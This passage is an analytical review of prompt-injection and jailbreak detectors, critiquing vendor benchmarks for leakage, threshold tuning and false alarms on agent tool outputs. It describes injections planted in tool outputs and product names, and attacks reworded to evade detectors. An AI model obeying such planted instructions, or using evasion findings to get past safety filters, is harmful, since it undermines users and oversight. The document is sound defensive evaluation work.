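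There is better evidence for a difference in settings. Azure caught 27.3% of attacks with 2.8% false positives in Johnston's test, and 27.9% with 2.4% in GuardionAI's. Between the same tests, Bedrock's detection rate fell from 46.3% to 5.7%, and its false-positive rate from 9.8% to 0.3%. If GuardionAI's attacks had simply been harder, Azure's detection rate should have fallen too. Both of Bedrock's rates fell, as they would if GuardionAI had chosen a more lenient setting. Azure's Prompt Shields return only a yes or no, which leaves a tester less to adjust. Two products in two tests can't prove this, and Bedrock's weakness in some languages might explain part of the pattern.

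GuardionAI says it used "medium to medium-high" sensitivity for every product, but that isn't precise enough for anyone to repeat the test. Google's "HIGH" confidence level flags the least text, whereas high sensitivity would flag the most, so a reader can't tell which Google level counts as medium-high. An outsider also can't check the attack texts, the labels, the language mix or the Bedrock tier. According to Mozilla.ai's guardrail documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they share conditions such as the dataset revision. By that rule, none of these Bedrock figures can be compared with another.

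### How often the publisher comes first

GuardionAI, Alice, Fiddler AI and NeuralTrust each rank their own product first. NeuralTrust reports that its jailbreak detector beats Bedrock's by 18 percentage points and Azure's by 59 at matched false-positive rates.

Guardrails AI, which makes open-source and commercial filters, launched an index of more than 20 guardrails in February 2025. *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) calls the company a top performer across several of the index's six categories. The company's jailbreak detector ranks first in the *AI Guardrails Index* with a score of 0.8118, just ahead of Claude 3 Haiku, a general language model from Anthropic, at 0.8101. Guardrails AI also leads its own table for detecting invented facts, by 0.7662 to 0.7516.

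The jailbreak result is effectively a tie. The index lists 2,950 attack samples, so sampling error alone would typically shift a detection rate of 80% by about 0.7 percentage points, more than four times the gap. The scoring rule may also have helped the winner. Guardrails AI credits its detector with a high "Max F1", which usually means the F1 at whichever threshold works best on the test data. Choosing the threshold this way can help a detector that outputs a score, but not a language model that answers only yes or no, because it has no threshold to adjust.

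In *Sentinel*, Ivry and Nahum (2025) of Qualifire compare their company's detector, also called Sentinel, with only one other, an open-source detector from ProtectAI. On Qualifire's own benchmark, Sentinel scores 97.6% and ProtectAI's detector 65.2% (F1 scores, not detection rates). Sentinel also scores 7 to 32 points higher on three public benchmarks, so its lead doesn't depend on Qualifire's benchmark alone. But outperforming one detector doesn't establish that Sentinel is "state-of-the-art", and its training data included private texts that outsiders can't inspect.

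One of Ivry and Nahum's results also needs correcting. On their internal test set, they give Sentinel a precision of 0.986, a detection rate of 0.991 and an F1 of 0.980, but an F1 calculated from a single set of counts can't be lower than both precision and detection rate. The F1 and precision columns were most likely swapped.

The publisher comes first in all six of these comparisons, counting Guardrails AI's jailbreak table. GuardionAI tested four products, Alice and Guardrails AI six each, and Qualifire two. If the products in each test were equally good and the tests were fair, the chance of all four publishers winning would be about 1 in 288. Some of them may have the best product in their test, but a vendor that finishes second can also withhold the result, or change the test or improve its product until it wins, and buyers see only what it publishes.

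These four winners were also never tested against one another. They were compared mostly with the big cloud providers' filters and free models, so a buyer can't use the four tables to choose among the four winners.

Wu and Maslowski, who were not promoting a commercial product, tested their own system, CourtGuard, which uses two language models to generate opposing arguments about whether a prompt is an attack and a third to decide. They found that it was generally worse at detecting injections than a single model asked directly, though it raised fewer false alarms.

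Wu and Maslowski's paper also shows how easily other people can misuse a vendor's score. They ran Qualifire's benchmark and concluded that all four of their results with two small models beat ProtectAI's 65.2%. But they were comparing their own accuracies, which ranged from 66.3% to 76.0%, with ProtectAI's F1 score. By F1, their systems scored between 45.1% and 66.5%, and three of the four did worse than ProtectAI's detector.

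### Gate AI's matched thresholds

Constellation Network took more care than most vendors to make its benchmark fair. It published the benchmark in May 2026, when it announced its own filter, Gate AI. Goehausen and Sousa scored the filter on 16 public datasets with 12,111 samples. They used one threshold for all the datasets instead of tuning it to each, and limited false positives to 1% overall. Gate caught 95.4% of attacks and had an F1 of 97.4%. It ranked first on eight of the 15 datasets that have a published score for a rival, and between second and seventh on the others.

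The F1 of 97.4% is less remarkable than it looks because most of the samples are attacks. Goehausen and Sousa calculate that a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84.4% on their data. The same baseline can be calculated from vendors' published results, and it varies a great deal between their tests.

| Test | Share of attacks | F1 of a filter that flags everything | F1 of the publisher's product |
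|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | About 34% | 0.51 | 0.857 |
| Qualifire's benchmark | About 40% | 0.57 | 0.976 |
| GuardionAI | 55–59% | 0.71–0.74 | 0.863 |
| Gate AI | About 73% | 0.84 | 0.974 |

Alice and GuardionAI report almost the same F1 for their own products, but Alice's is much further above what a useless filter would score.

Before comparing Gate's F1 score with a rival's on a dataset, Goehausen and Sousa reset Gate's threshold so that its false-positive rate matches the rival's published rate. This avoids the problem with GuardionAI's table, where one product had 54 times the false-positive rate of another.

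Comparing products at the same false-positive rate can reverse a result. On ILION-Bench, a dataset of 400 role-play prompts, Gate's F1 at its usual threshold is 74.6%, and Lakera Guard's is 80.9%. But Lakera Guard flagged 29.5% of benign prompts to reach that score. When Gate's threshold is set to allow the same false-positive rate, its F1 rises to 83.9%. The matched comparison is fairer, but neither of its scores is much use to a customer who can't tolerate a 29.5% false-positive rate.

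Only two of the seven comparisons with Lakera truly match false-positive rates. Two more use only benign texts, so the false-positive rate is itself the score. In the remaining three, no false-positive rate for Lakera Guard was available, so Goehausen and Sousa assumed 1%. Gate's largest lead over Lakera, 30.2 percentage points, comes from one of those three. If Lakera Guard's real false-positive rate was lower than 1% there, the comparison favours Gate.

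Gate also benefits because Goehausen and Sousa choose the matched threshold on the same texts they then score. They acknowledge that this is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates the result. The effect can be larger on a small dataset. On BIPIA, a set of indirect injections from which they used 125 samples, Gate scores 80.2% at its usual threshold, behind the best rival's 88.0%. With a threshold chosen on those 125 samples to match the rival's zero false positives, Gate leads with 91.9%. For rivals other than Lakera, the paper includes a matched result only if the new threshold raises Gate's score.

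Matching thresholds also doesn't correct for differences in training. Goehausen and Sousa divided their data into five parts and scored each part with a version of Gate trained on the other four. Gate had therefore been trained on other texts from the same datasets, while its rivals may not have been.

Goehausen and Sousa also did not rerun the rival products. They took Lakera's results from papers by other researchers, including Palit and Woods, and from a paper by the developer of a competing system. Five of the seven Lakera comparisons rely on papers from 2024, so they compare a 2026 filter with a version of Lakera Guard that may be two years older.

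## How the test data decide the score

Constellation Network tested Gate AI on new texts from familiar datasets, which is standard practice. Two studies from 2026 measured how a detector's score changes when the test texts come from unfamiliar datasets.

### New texts or a new source

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Fomin of the security company Zenity combined 18 public datasets totaling 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin used them to train probes, which are simple classifiers whose input is the numbers a language model computes while processing a text.

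Fomin tested the probes in two ways. For ordinary cross-validation, Fomin shuffled all the texts and used the same five-part method as the Gate AI benchmark. For the "leave-one-dataset-out" test, Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

With a detector built on Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the curve was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on a new dataset. This means a randomly chosen benign text scored higher than a randomly chosen attack 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on the new dataset. Across four language models, the two results differed by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

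The drop in accuracy varied greatly between datasets. On Mosscap, a Lakera collection of attempts to extract a password, accuracy was 99.5% when the probe had trained on other Mosscap texts and 79.4% when it had not. On jayavibhav, a public collection, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On SafeGuard, another public collection, it fell by only 1.2 points. The cross-validation scores did not indicate which datasets would have large drops.

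One explanation is that the probes had learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only benign texts, so a probe could do well by learning that anything formatted like an office email is harmless. A separate classifier correctly identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin disabled 14 features that looked like such shortcuts, the area under the curve barely changed, and a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that mixed attacks with benign texts. Dataset recognition is probably part of the cause, but the study doesn't prove it.

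Some of the fall in the area under the curve may also be an artefact of pooling. Fomin combined the scores of 17 probes, one for each left-out dataset, and those scores may not share a scale. The drops in accuracy on individual datasets don't depend on the pooling.

Fomin trained these probes for the study, so the gap may be larger or smaller in released products. Still, the gap shows that a score above 0.99 on held-out texts from familiar datasets is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones.

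### Replaying an agent's work

In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026), Liu tested fifteen detectors that anyone can download, including models from Meta, ProtectAI and Qualifire. The aim was to see how they would perform inside an agent, where a detector has to screen tool outputs. These outputs are calendar entries, bank records and order confirmations, usually in formats such as YAML or JSON, and they look very different from the chat prompts and documents in most test sets.

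Liu first needed tool outputs that were certain to be benign. AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tools and supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu used a script rather than a language model to run those calls, with no attacks in the environment, and recorded what the tools returned. This gave 339 benign outputs from 97 tasks, so any flag on them was a false alarm.

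Liu generated injected outputs by planting an attack everywhere AgentDojo allows one, such as in the description of a calendar event, and running the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from its counterpart in the clean run and as benign if it was identical.

Liu needed this comparison because a simpler method, searching each output for the text of the attack, had failed. AgentDojo rearranges long text when it formats a tool's output, so the text no longer matched. The search therefore mislabelled every output carrying one of the main attacks as benign, and a detector that caught the attack would have been marked as raising a false alarm.

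Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Its 675 tasks produced 1,533 benign outputs. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu took 62 attack instructions from the InjecAgent collection and added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could write, producing 584 injected outputs. The third test set, with 1,200 benign texts and 2,435 injected ones, came from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

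### One detector, three scores

The table gives the detection rates of eight of the fifteen detectors at 1% false positives, with the threshold set separately for each test.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Sentinel (Qualifire) | 4.6% | 61.1% | 21.9% |
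| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

PIGuard, an open detector from university researchers, ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Sentinel had an F1 of 97.6% on its maker's benchmark but caught fewer than 5% of BIPIA's injections at a 1% false positive rate. These are different measures, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

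Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two benchmarks put a pair of detectors in the same order. It is 1 if the benchmarks agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it was 0.01, because the benchmarks agreed on 53 of the 105 pairs and disagreed on 52. A buyer who chose between two of these detectors by their BIPIA scores would have picked the one that did better on AgentDojo only about half the time.

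The correlation was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. Neither is statistically significant, but with only fifteen detectors, even a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach significance. There is therefore strong evidence that a detector's ranking on one benchmark is an unreliable guide to its ranking on another, but weaker evidence that the rankings on two agent benchmarks are unrelated.

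The exact AgentDojo percentages are less reliable than they look, because a few benign outputs can change them a lot. Liu ran the tasks once for each of three attack templates, so the 585 benign outputs are 195 outputs counted three times. With a 1% limit on false positives, only one or two distinct outputs can exceed the threshold. PIGuard gives the message "Password updated." the highest possible score, 1.00, and a couple of outputs like that are enough to push its threshold above the scores of almost all attacks.

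However, the contrast between the benchmarks doesn't depend on this. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 92.6% of BIPIA's injections and flagged 0.2% of the benign texts. On AgentDojo, it caught 73.1% of the injections and flagged 20.0% of the benign texts.

The benchmarks also define attacks differently. One group of BIPIA's injections consists of instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the original Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. Some of Prompt Guard 2's misses on BIPIA are texts it was never meant to flag, because it is designed to detect only explicit attempts to override instructions. Changing the share of harmless-task injections in a test would change the detectors' scores and probably their ranking.

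Liu also tested two general language models as judges, giving them the user's request and the tool output. The judges caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the two agent benchmarks, but only 15% and 8% on BIPIA. Liu asked the judges about actions the user had not requested, which fits AgentDojo's attacks better than many of BIPIA's.

### False alarms carry over better

At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged from none to more than 90% of benign tool outputs. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of the task's tool outputs, because dropping the output or stopping the task would prevent the system from completing the user's request.

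| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

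With no attacker present, PIGuard flagged fewer than a third of the outputs in AgentDojo but would have blocked three-fifths of the tasks. The share of tasks is higher because each task has about 3.5 outputs on average, and one false alarm is enough to stop it.

The rank correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67 for false positives, compared with 0.28 for detection. A detector that raises many false alarms on one set of tool outputs will therefore tend to do so on another, although its false positive rate can still change a lot, as Prismor's did.

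False positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict the rates on agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. A vendor that measured false positives on emails could truthfully advertise a rate of about 1% for a detector that would make an agent nearly unusable.

The format and labelling of the test data can change a detector's false-positive rate. When Liu removed the field names from the AgentDojo outputs, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its detection rate hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text, and a tester who overlooks this setting can greatly overstate its false-positive rate. On τ-bench, Sheltron flagged 4.4% of benign outputs when Liu correctly labelled them as tool results and 85.6% when Liu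 used the label "other".

### What PIGuard had trained on

PIGuard's reputation comes partly from its scores on BIPIA. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared open detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables. PIGuard had an F1 of 0.86 on the emails and 0.91 on the tables, and Mozilla.ai concluded that it was effective against indirect injections. Researchers at WashU developed PIGuard, and the university's news item *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* said PIGuard took "the top spot among all models tested", although Qualifire's Sentinel had a slightly higher F1 on the emails.

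Mozilla.ai described the test as out-of-distribution, meaning that its texts were unlike those the detectors had trained on. For PIGuard, this was wrong. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, the paper that introduced the detector under its earlier name, list 558 benign and 558 injected texts from BIPIA's training set among their training data. (The second author is a different Liu.)

In Mozilla.ai's tests, the attacks were hidden in emails and tables, but the benign texts were prompts from a separate dataset, WildGuardMix. A detector could separate the two groups by format without recognising an injection. The table test also had twice as many attacks as benign texts, so a filter that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.80. In the email test, PIGuard's precision and detection rate imply that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the benign prompts.

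Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for exact copies of BIPIA texts. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, but none from the test half. The training data also contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean code texts.

Liu's detection rate of 95.1% for PIGuard covers only the half of the test attacks that its developers hadn't used in training. With both halves included, the rate was 97.9%. Removing the attacks used in training made little difference because the remaining ones were written in the same way and inserted into the same kinds of text.

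### Familiar wording in an unfamiliar place

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts with a generic task sentence attached, not inside tool outputs. Liu could therefore separate the effect of an attack's wording from that of the surrounding text. When Liu placed the InjecAgent attacks in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack that was in its training data and 55.8% of those with an attack that was not.

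PIGuard did not measurably benefit from having seen the wording of attacks beforehand. Only nine attacks were new to it, and they account for roughly 90 of the 584 outputs, so chance could shift the figure for new attacks by five points or more. A small benefit could therefore have gone undetected, but a large one is unlikely.

By contrast, Liu found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in five of the public datasets behind Horizon-Labs's training set, the ones with injections in documents and tool responses. Horizon-Labs was still the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that overlap in the wording of attacks matters much less.

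This conclusion fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, the only two detectors with enough published data to audit. Other results fit it less well. Sheltron, trained on agent data, caught 95.2% of the injections on τ-bench but only 20.1% on AgentDojo. Prismor, trained on ordinary prompts, caught 72.2% on AgentDojo. Liu attributes Prismor's result to the style of AgentDojo's attacks, which are blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, much like the attacks in prompt collections. If so, scores also depend on how closely the style of the attacks matches the training data, even if exact overlap in wording makes no difference.

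The detectors also differ in age, size and design. Liu didn't train any detectors, but a better-controlled experiment would train two copies of one model on the same attacks, one with the attacks as short prompts and the other with them inside tool outputs, and compare the results.

Liu's detection rates are best read as upper limits. The attacks came from fixed public lists, and an attacker who adapted to a detector would evade it more often.

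### A perfect score on a self-built test

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports an F1 of 1.000 for prompt-shield, an open-source detection tool, on a benchmark built for the paper. The benchmark has 80 documents made from six templates, such as a financial report or a team email. Thirty contain an attack, one for each combination of the six templates and five styles of attack. The other 50 have a harmless paragraph where the attack would be.

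Munirathinam designed the detectors first and then used a script to generate all 80 test documents. Munirathinam acknowledges that the test was built with knowledge of what the detectors measure. One detector looks for a sudden change in writing style and ignores texts shorter than 100 tokens. Every document in the test has at least 150 tokens, and the attacks include commands in capital letters, which differ sharply from the business prose around them. The test therefore checks whether the detectors work as designed, but it can't show how often real attacks have the features they look for.

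This is a problem even if none of the 80 documents appears in the training data, because a held-out test must be independent of more than the training data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the outside test data are not used to design the detector's features, fit the model, choose between models or set the threshold. Munirathinam's benchmark does not meet this standard because its test data played a part in designing the detector's features.

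Munirathinam later tested prompt-shield on 50 new documents, 30 of which contained attacks reworded to match the tone of the surrounding text. The combined tool caught 22 of the 30 attacks. Its F1 score fell to 0.815, which implies that it also flagged two of the 20 benign documents. The style detector alone caught none of the attacks.

Munirathinam overstates that last result by presenting it as a fall from 1.000 to 0.000. The perfect score came from the style detector combined with 26 older detectors, which had already caught 24 of the 30 original attacks by themselves. The fair comparison is with the combined tool's score on the new documents, 0.815. Those documents came from templates, so even 0.815 may be too high for real documents.

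### Leaks, shared generators and new domains

A test set can be too close to a detector's training data. In the simplest case, a leak, the training data contain the test texts themselves, so the detector can get the right answers by memorizing them. A developer can find exact copies with a text search and remove them.

The other is a shared generator, where the training and test texts are different but come from the same template, author or collection. PIGuard's BIPIA score and Fomin's cross-validation scores are examples. Searching the training data for copies of the test texts may find nothing, but the score can still be far higher than the detector would achieve on texts from other sources.

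In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report that their detector caught 99.9% of 4,417 Russian injections, missing four. They searched their training data and found that at least 27.1% of this test set, about 1,200 texts, overlapped with it. Removing those texts would change the score little, because the detector missed at most four of the remaining 3,220, which is still a detection rate of about 99.9%.

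The detector caught nearly all the attacks in the Russian set, but 88% of the same 4,417 attacks in English. The other 14 detectors in the comparison caught between 53% and 93% of the Russian set. Oblakov and colleagues built the detector mainly for Russian, so its near-perfect score could mean that it is good at detecting attacks in that language. The score could also reflect reworded copies of test attacks in the training data that their search missed, or the same team having assembled both the test set and the training data. They were unusually candid in publishing their overlap figure, but it can't settle which explanation is right.

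Overlap figures depend on how the developer searched. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, a finding of "no contamination detected" holds only for the search method used and the data the auditor could see. Liu's search compared the first 80 characters of each attack, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

Test data can also enter at an earlier stage of training, because developers usually build detectors on general language models already trained on much of the public internet. Goehausen and Sousa write that BIPIA and other public injection sets "almost certainly" appear in that material, for their own product and for its competitors. Such exposure probably helps less than training on labelled examples, because the model doesn't necessarily learn which texts count as attacks. Liu could rule out this exposure in one case, the Llama judge, whose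 training data end in December 2023, six months before the release of AgentDojo. The judge still caught 55% of AgentDojo's injections.

In a real change of domain, the test texts come from sources, formats or settings that played no part in training, as with Fomin's left-out datasets and PIGuard's results on AgentDojo. Other tests change the domain only partly. Shire and Kim took some of their difficult benign prompts from LMSYS, a chat collection absent from their detectors' benign training data, and others from two collections they had already used, in paraphrased form, for training. They verified that none of the test prompts appeared in the training data, but only the LMSYS prompts came from a new source.

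A detector can score poorly on new data because the task has changed, as well as because it copes badly with a new domain. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But JBB-Behaviors consists of plainly worded requests, some harmful and some benign, and ProtectAI v2 is an injection detector. Fomin found that it caught 74% of jailbreaks but none of the plainly harmful requests in two other datasets. The zero in *GuardNet* is therefore probably due more to the choice of test than to memorisation.

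### Closed commercial services

Liu tested only detectors that could be downloaded, so the study gives no scores for services such as Lakera Guard, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or Azure's Prompt Shields. PIGuard's developers released their training data, which allowed Liu to show that PIGuard's best score was inflated. Outsiders can send texts to a service, but they can't search its training data for evidence of the same problem if the vendor keeps the data private.

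A commercial service's score can also depend heavily on the test. In 2024, Li and Liu ran Lakera Guard on Lakera's own PINT benchmark and on BIPIA. It caught 96.4% of PINT's attacks and let through 99.2% of its benign texts, but caught only 12.0% of BIPIA's injections. Li and Liu were promoting a competing detector, and Lakera may not regard all of BIPIA's harmless diversions as attacks. Lakera has also had two years to improve the product. But both scores are for the same service, so the 84-point gap most likely comes from the difference between the two sets of attacks.

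## What independent tests of the products found

In three studies published in 2025 and 2026, researchers who do not sell filters tested Lakera Guard alongside dozens of other systems. The detection rates they reported for Lakera Guard range from 50% to more than 99%, and the false-positive rates from under 1% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in test data, labels and settings.

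### An early test from Edinburgh

Palit and Woods, of the University of Edinburgh, looked for guardrail products in August 2024 and found 13, nine of them proprietary. They published results for seven: four open-source tools and three closed services (Lakera Guard, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields and Calypso AI Moderator).

Palit and Woods built their 500 prompts around four imaginary applications: a French translator, a personal finance assistant, a tool that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. They wrote some of the attacks by hand and generated the rest with three public tools. Each product screened the prompts alone and then with the application's system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) in front. They also tested the products on a public collection from the software company deepset, with 263 attacks and 399 benign prompts. Each cell below gives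 the detection rate and then the false-positive rate.

| Product | Prompt alone | With system prompt | deepset collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% / 5.7% | 70.9% / 14.0% | 70.7% / 0.7% |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 36.4% / 6.6% | 48.0% / 7.4% | 38.9% / 0.0% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% / 8.2% | 31.9% / 9.9% | 44.4% / 7.2% |
| LLM Guard (open source) | 60.4% / 12.3% | 56.2% / 36.3% | 41.4% / 1.0% |

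Lakera Guard caught 21 percentage points more attacks with the system prompt attached, perhaps because a conflicting instruction is easier to detect alongside the instructions it contradicts. Its false alarms also rose, from 7 of the 121 benign prompts to 17. Azure's filter caught 12 percentage points more attacks, with one more false alarm. ProtectAI's LLM Guard caught fewer attacks with the system prompt than without it and flagged three times as many benign prompts. A published rate can therefore depend on whether the filter receives only the user's words or the application's instructions as well.

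The source of the attacks affected the results even more. With the system prompt attached, Lakera Guard detected all of the attacks from one of the three tools but only 17% of those from another.

This breakdown by source doesn't fully agree with the overall results, so only its large contrasts deserve much trust. It shows GPT-3.5-Turbo missing every handwritten attack once the system prompt is attached, but the model's overall detection rate in the same test is 98.9%, which means it missed about four of the 379 attacks.

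Palit and Woods report that all the tools did better on the deepset collection. They suggest that its attacks are simpler and that many vendors may have trained on it. Lakera Guard caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than it did on the 500 prompts. Some other tools improved mostly because the measure was accuracy. About 60% of the deepset prompts are benign, compared with 24% of the 500, so a filter that flags almost nothing scores higher there. One open-source scanner's accuracy rose from 34% to 61% while its detection rate fell from 13% to 2%.

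The test used attacks drawn from researchers' techniques and tools, not from records of real incidents. It is also about two years old, so the products may have changed since.

### General models against specialised systems

Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024), in *BELLS*, argued that vendors' in-house figures "cannot form a solid basis for comparison" and proposed a set of tests for third parties to run. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), two of whom had worked on *BELLS*, compared five specialised systems with six general language models in January and February 2025. They simply asked the general models whether a prompt was harmful. All six scored higher than every specialised system.

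The title refers to an idea from AI research that general methods with enough computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse requires a model with broad abilities. But the comparison covers less of the market than that conclusion suggests, because Lakera Guard was the only closed product among the five. The best of the five, NVIDIA's NeMo, was GPT-3.5, a general model, with a more elaborate instruction.

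The test used 330 plainly harmful requests, 330 benign ones and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. Detecting jailbreaks counted for a quarter of the score, detecting plainly harmful requests for another quarter, and avoiding false positives for half. A filter that flags everything scores 0.5, as does one that flags nothing. The two detection columns in the published ranking appear to be swapped, because the figures headed "adversarial" match the separate results for plainly harmful requests. The table below corrects this.

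| System | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful requests caught | False-positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best general model) | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large (worst general model) | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
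| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

LLM Guard lost most of its points on plain harmful requests, which a jailbreak detector isn't built to catch. On jailbreaks alone, it caught more than the general models Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 and had fewer false positives than either. Mariaccia and colleagues defend the combined score by arguing that a real application faces every kind of misuse. That is a good argument against relying on a jailbreak detector alone, but it doesn't show that LLM Guard is bad at detecting jailbreaks.

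GPT-4 also had an advantage because Mariaccia and colleagues had used it to label the prompts before human reviewers checked the harmful and borderline ones. The researchers acknowledge that some bias may remain.

### BELLS-O and its three jobs

Mariaccia worked with Leonhard Waibl and Felix Michalak on a larger successor, *BELLS-O*, which revised the 2025 conclusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave the work a grant, and none of the three sells guardrails. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Fourteen were general models and 19 were specialised, but only three of the specialised systems were closed services: Lakera Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and a content filter from Microsoft's Azure.

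This time the team tested each specialised system only on the task it was built for. For content moderation, the systems judged 1,400 requests and 1,300 pairs of requests and answers, in most cases five times. For jailbreaks, they judged about 19,000 prompts from four collections, and for prompt injections about 2,200 from two, once each. The team gave the general models the same short instruction throughout, to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful.

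An early run shows how easily a test can favour one system. A small model from Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful requests and outscored the other systems by a wide margin. The team had generated some of those requests with another Mistral model, and suspected that the small model was detecting traces of that model's style. When a different model rewrote those requests, the small model's score fell to 94% and the other systems' scores changed little.

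**Content moderation.** The best specialised systems performed about as well as the best general ones. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate for a selection of systems, along with the average time each took to judge one request.

| System | Kind | Requests | Answers | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised, downloadable | 94.9% / 0.0% | 95.8% / 0.0% | 0.19 |
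| gpt-oss-120b | General, downloadable | 93.5% / 0.3% | 94.6% / 0.2% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | General, closed | 89.5% / 0.3% | 95.4% / 0.0% | 1.04 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised, closed | 89.6% / 20.3% | 93.9% / 14.0% | 0.21 |
| OpenAI moderation | Specialised, closed | 74.1% / 2.3% | 69.9% / 0.7% | 0.34 |
| Azure text filter | Specialised, closed | 52.9% / 1.7% | Not reported | Not timed |

The three closed services did worse than Qwen3Guard, which anyone can download. However, Azure's low score of 52.9% reflects the range of the test more than the quality of the filter. Microsoft built the filter for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. It caught at least 90% of the requests about hate, sex and self-harm, and 74% of those about physical harm. Most of its misses were in areas such as hacking, where it caught 7%, and privacy, where it caught 13%. A buyer who needs those areas covered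 would be better off with another product.

The result for Qwen3Guard, the top scorer, also depends on its settings. It sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the 94.9% figure includes "controversial" labels as detections. If only "unsafe" counts, its detection rate on requests is 82.3%.

The general models did better on jailbreaks than the specialised detectors. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful prompts with a false-positive rate of 15.9%. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the five specialised detectors and 14.2% for the general models. Seventeen of the 19 systems caught less than half of the harmful prompts that used one kind of disguise, and the other two also flagged most of the benign prompts that used it.

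The order reversed again on prompt injections, with the dedicated detectors ahead of the general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of the injections with 14.4% false positives, and PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3%. The best general model caught 69.2%. Most of that gap comes from the deepset collection, where the injected instructions are often fairly harmless. On the other collection, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%, close to PIGuard's 99.0%.

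The *BELLS-O* team also asked the general models whether a prompt was harmful rather than whether it contained an injection, so a model that correctly recognised a harmless payload was marked as missing the injection. The team accepts that an instruction written for injections might narrow the gap. PIGuard's result may be too favourable if, as suspected, many detectors have trained on the deepset collection.

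Lakera Guard took 0.21 seconds per prompt on the jailbreak and injection sets, and GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds. In an agent that checks 20 tool calls one after another, Lakera Guard would add about 4 seconds and GPT-5.2 about 25. GPT-5.2 cost $1.05 per 1,000 prompts, so screening a million prompts would cost about $1,050, compared with about $62 for the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano was almost as good on jailbreaks, detecting 89% with an 18% false-positive rate, but it took 1.8 seconds per prompt.

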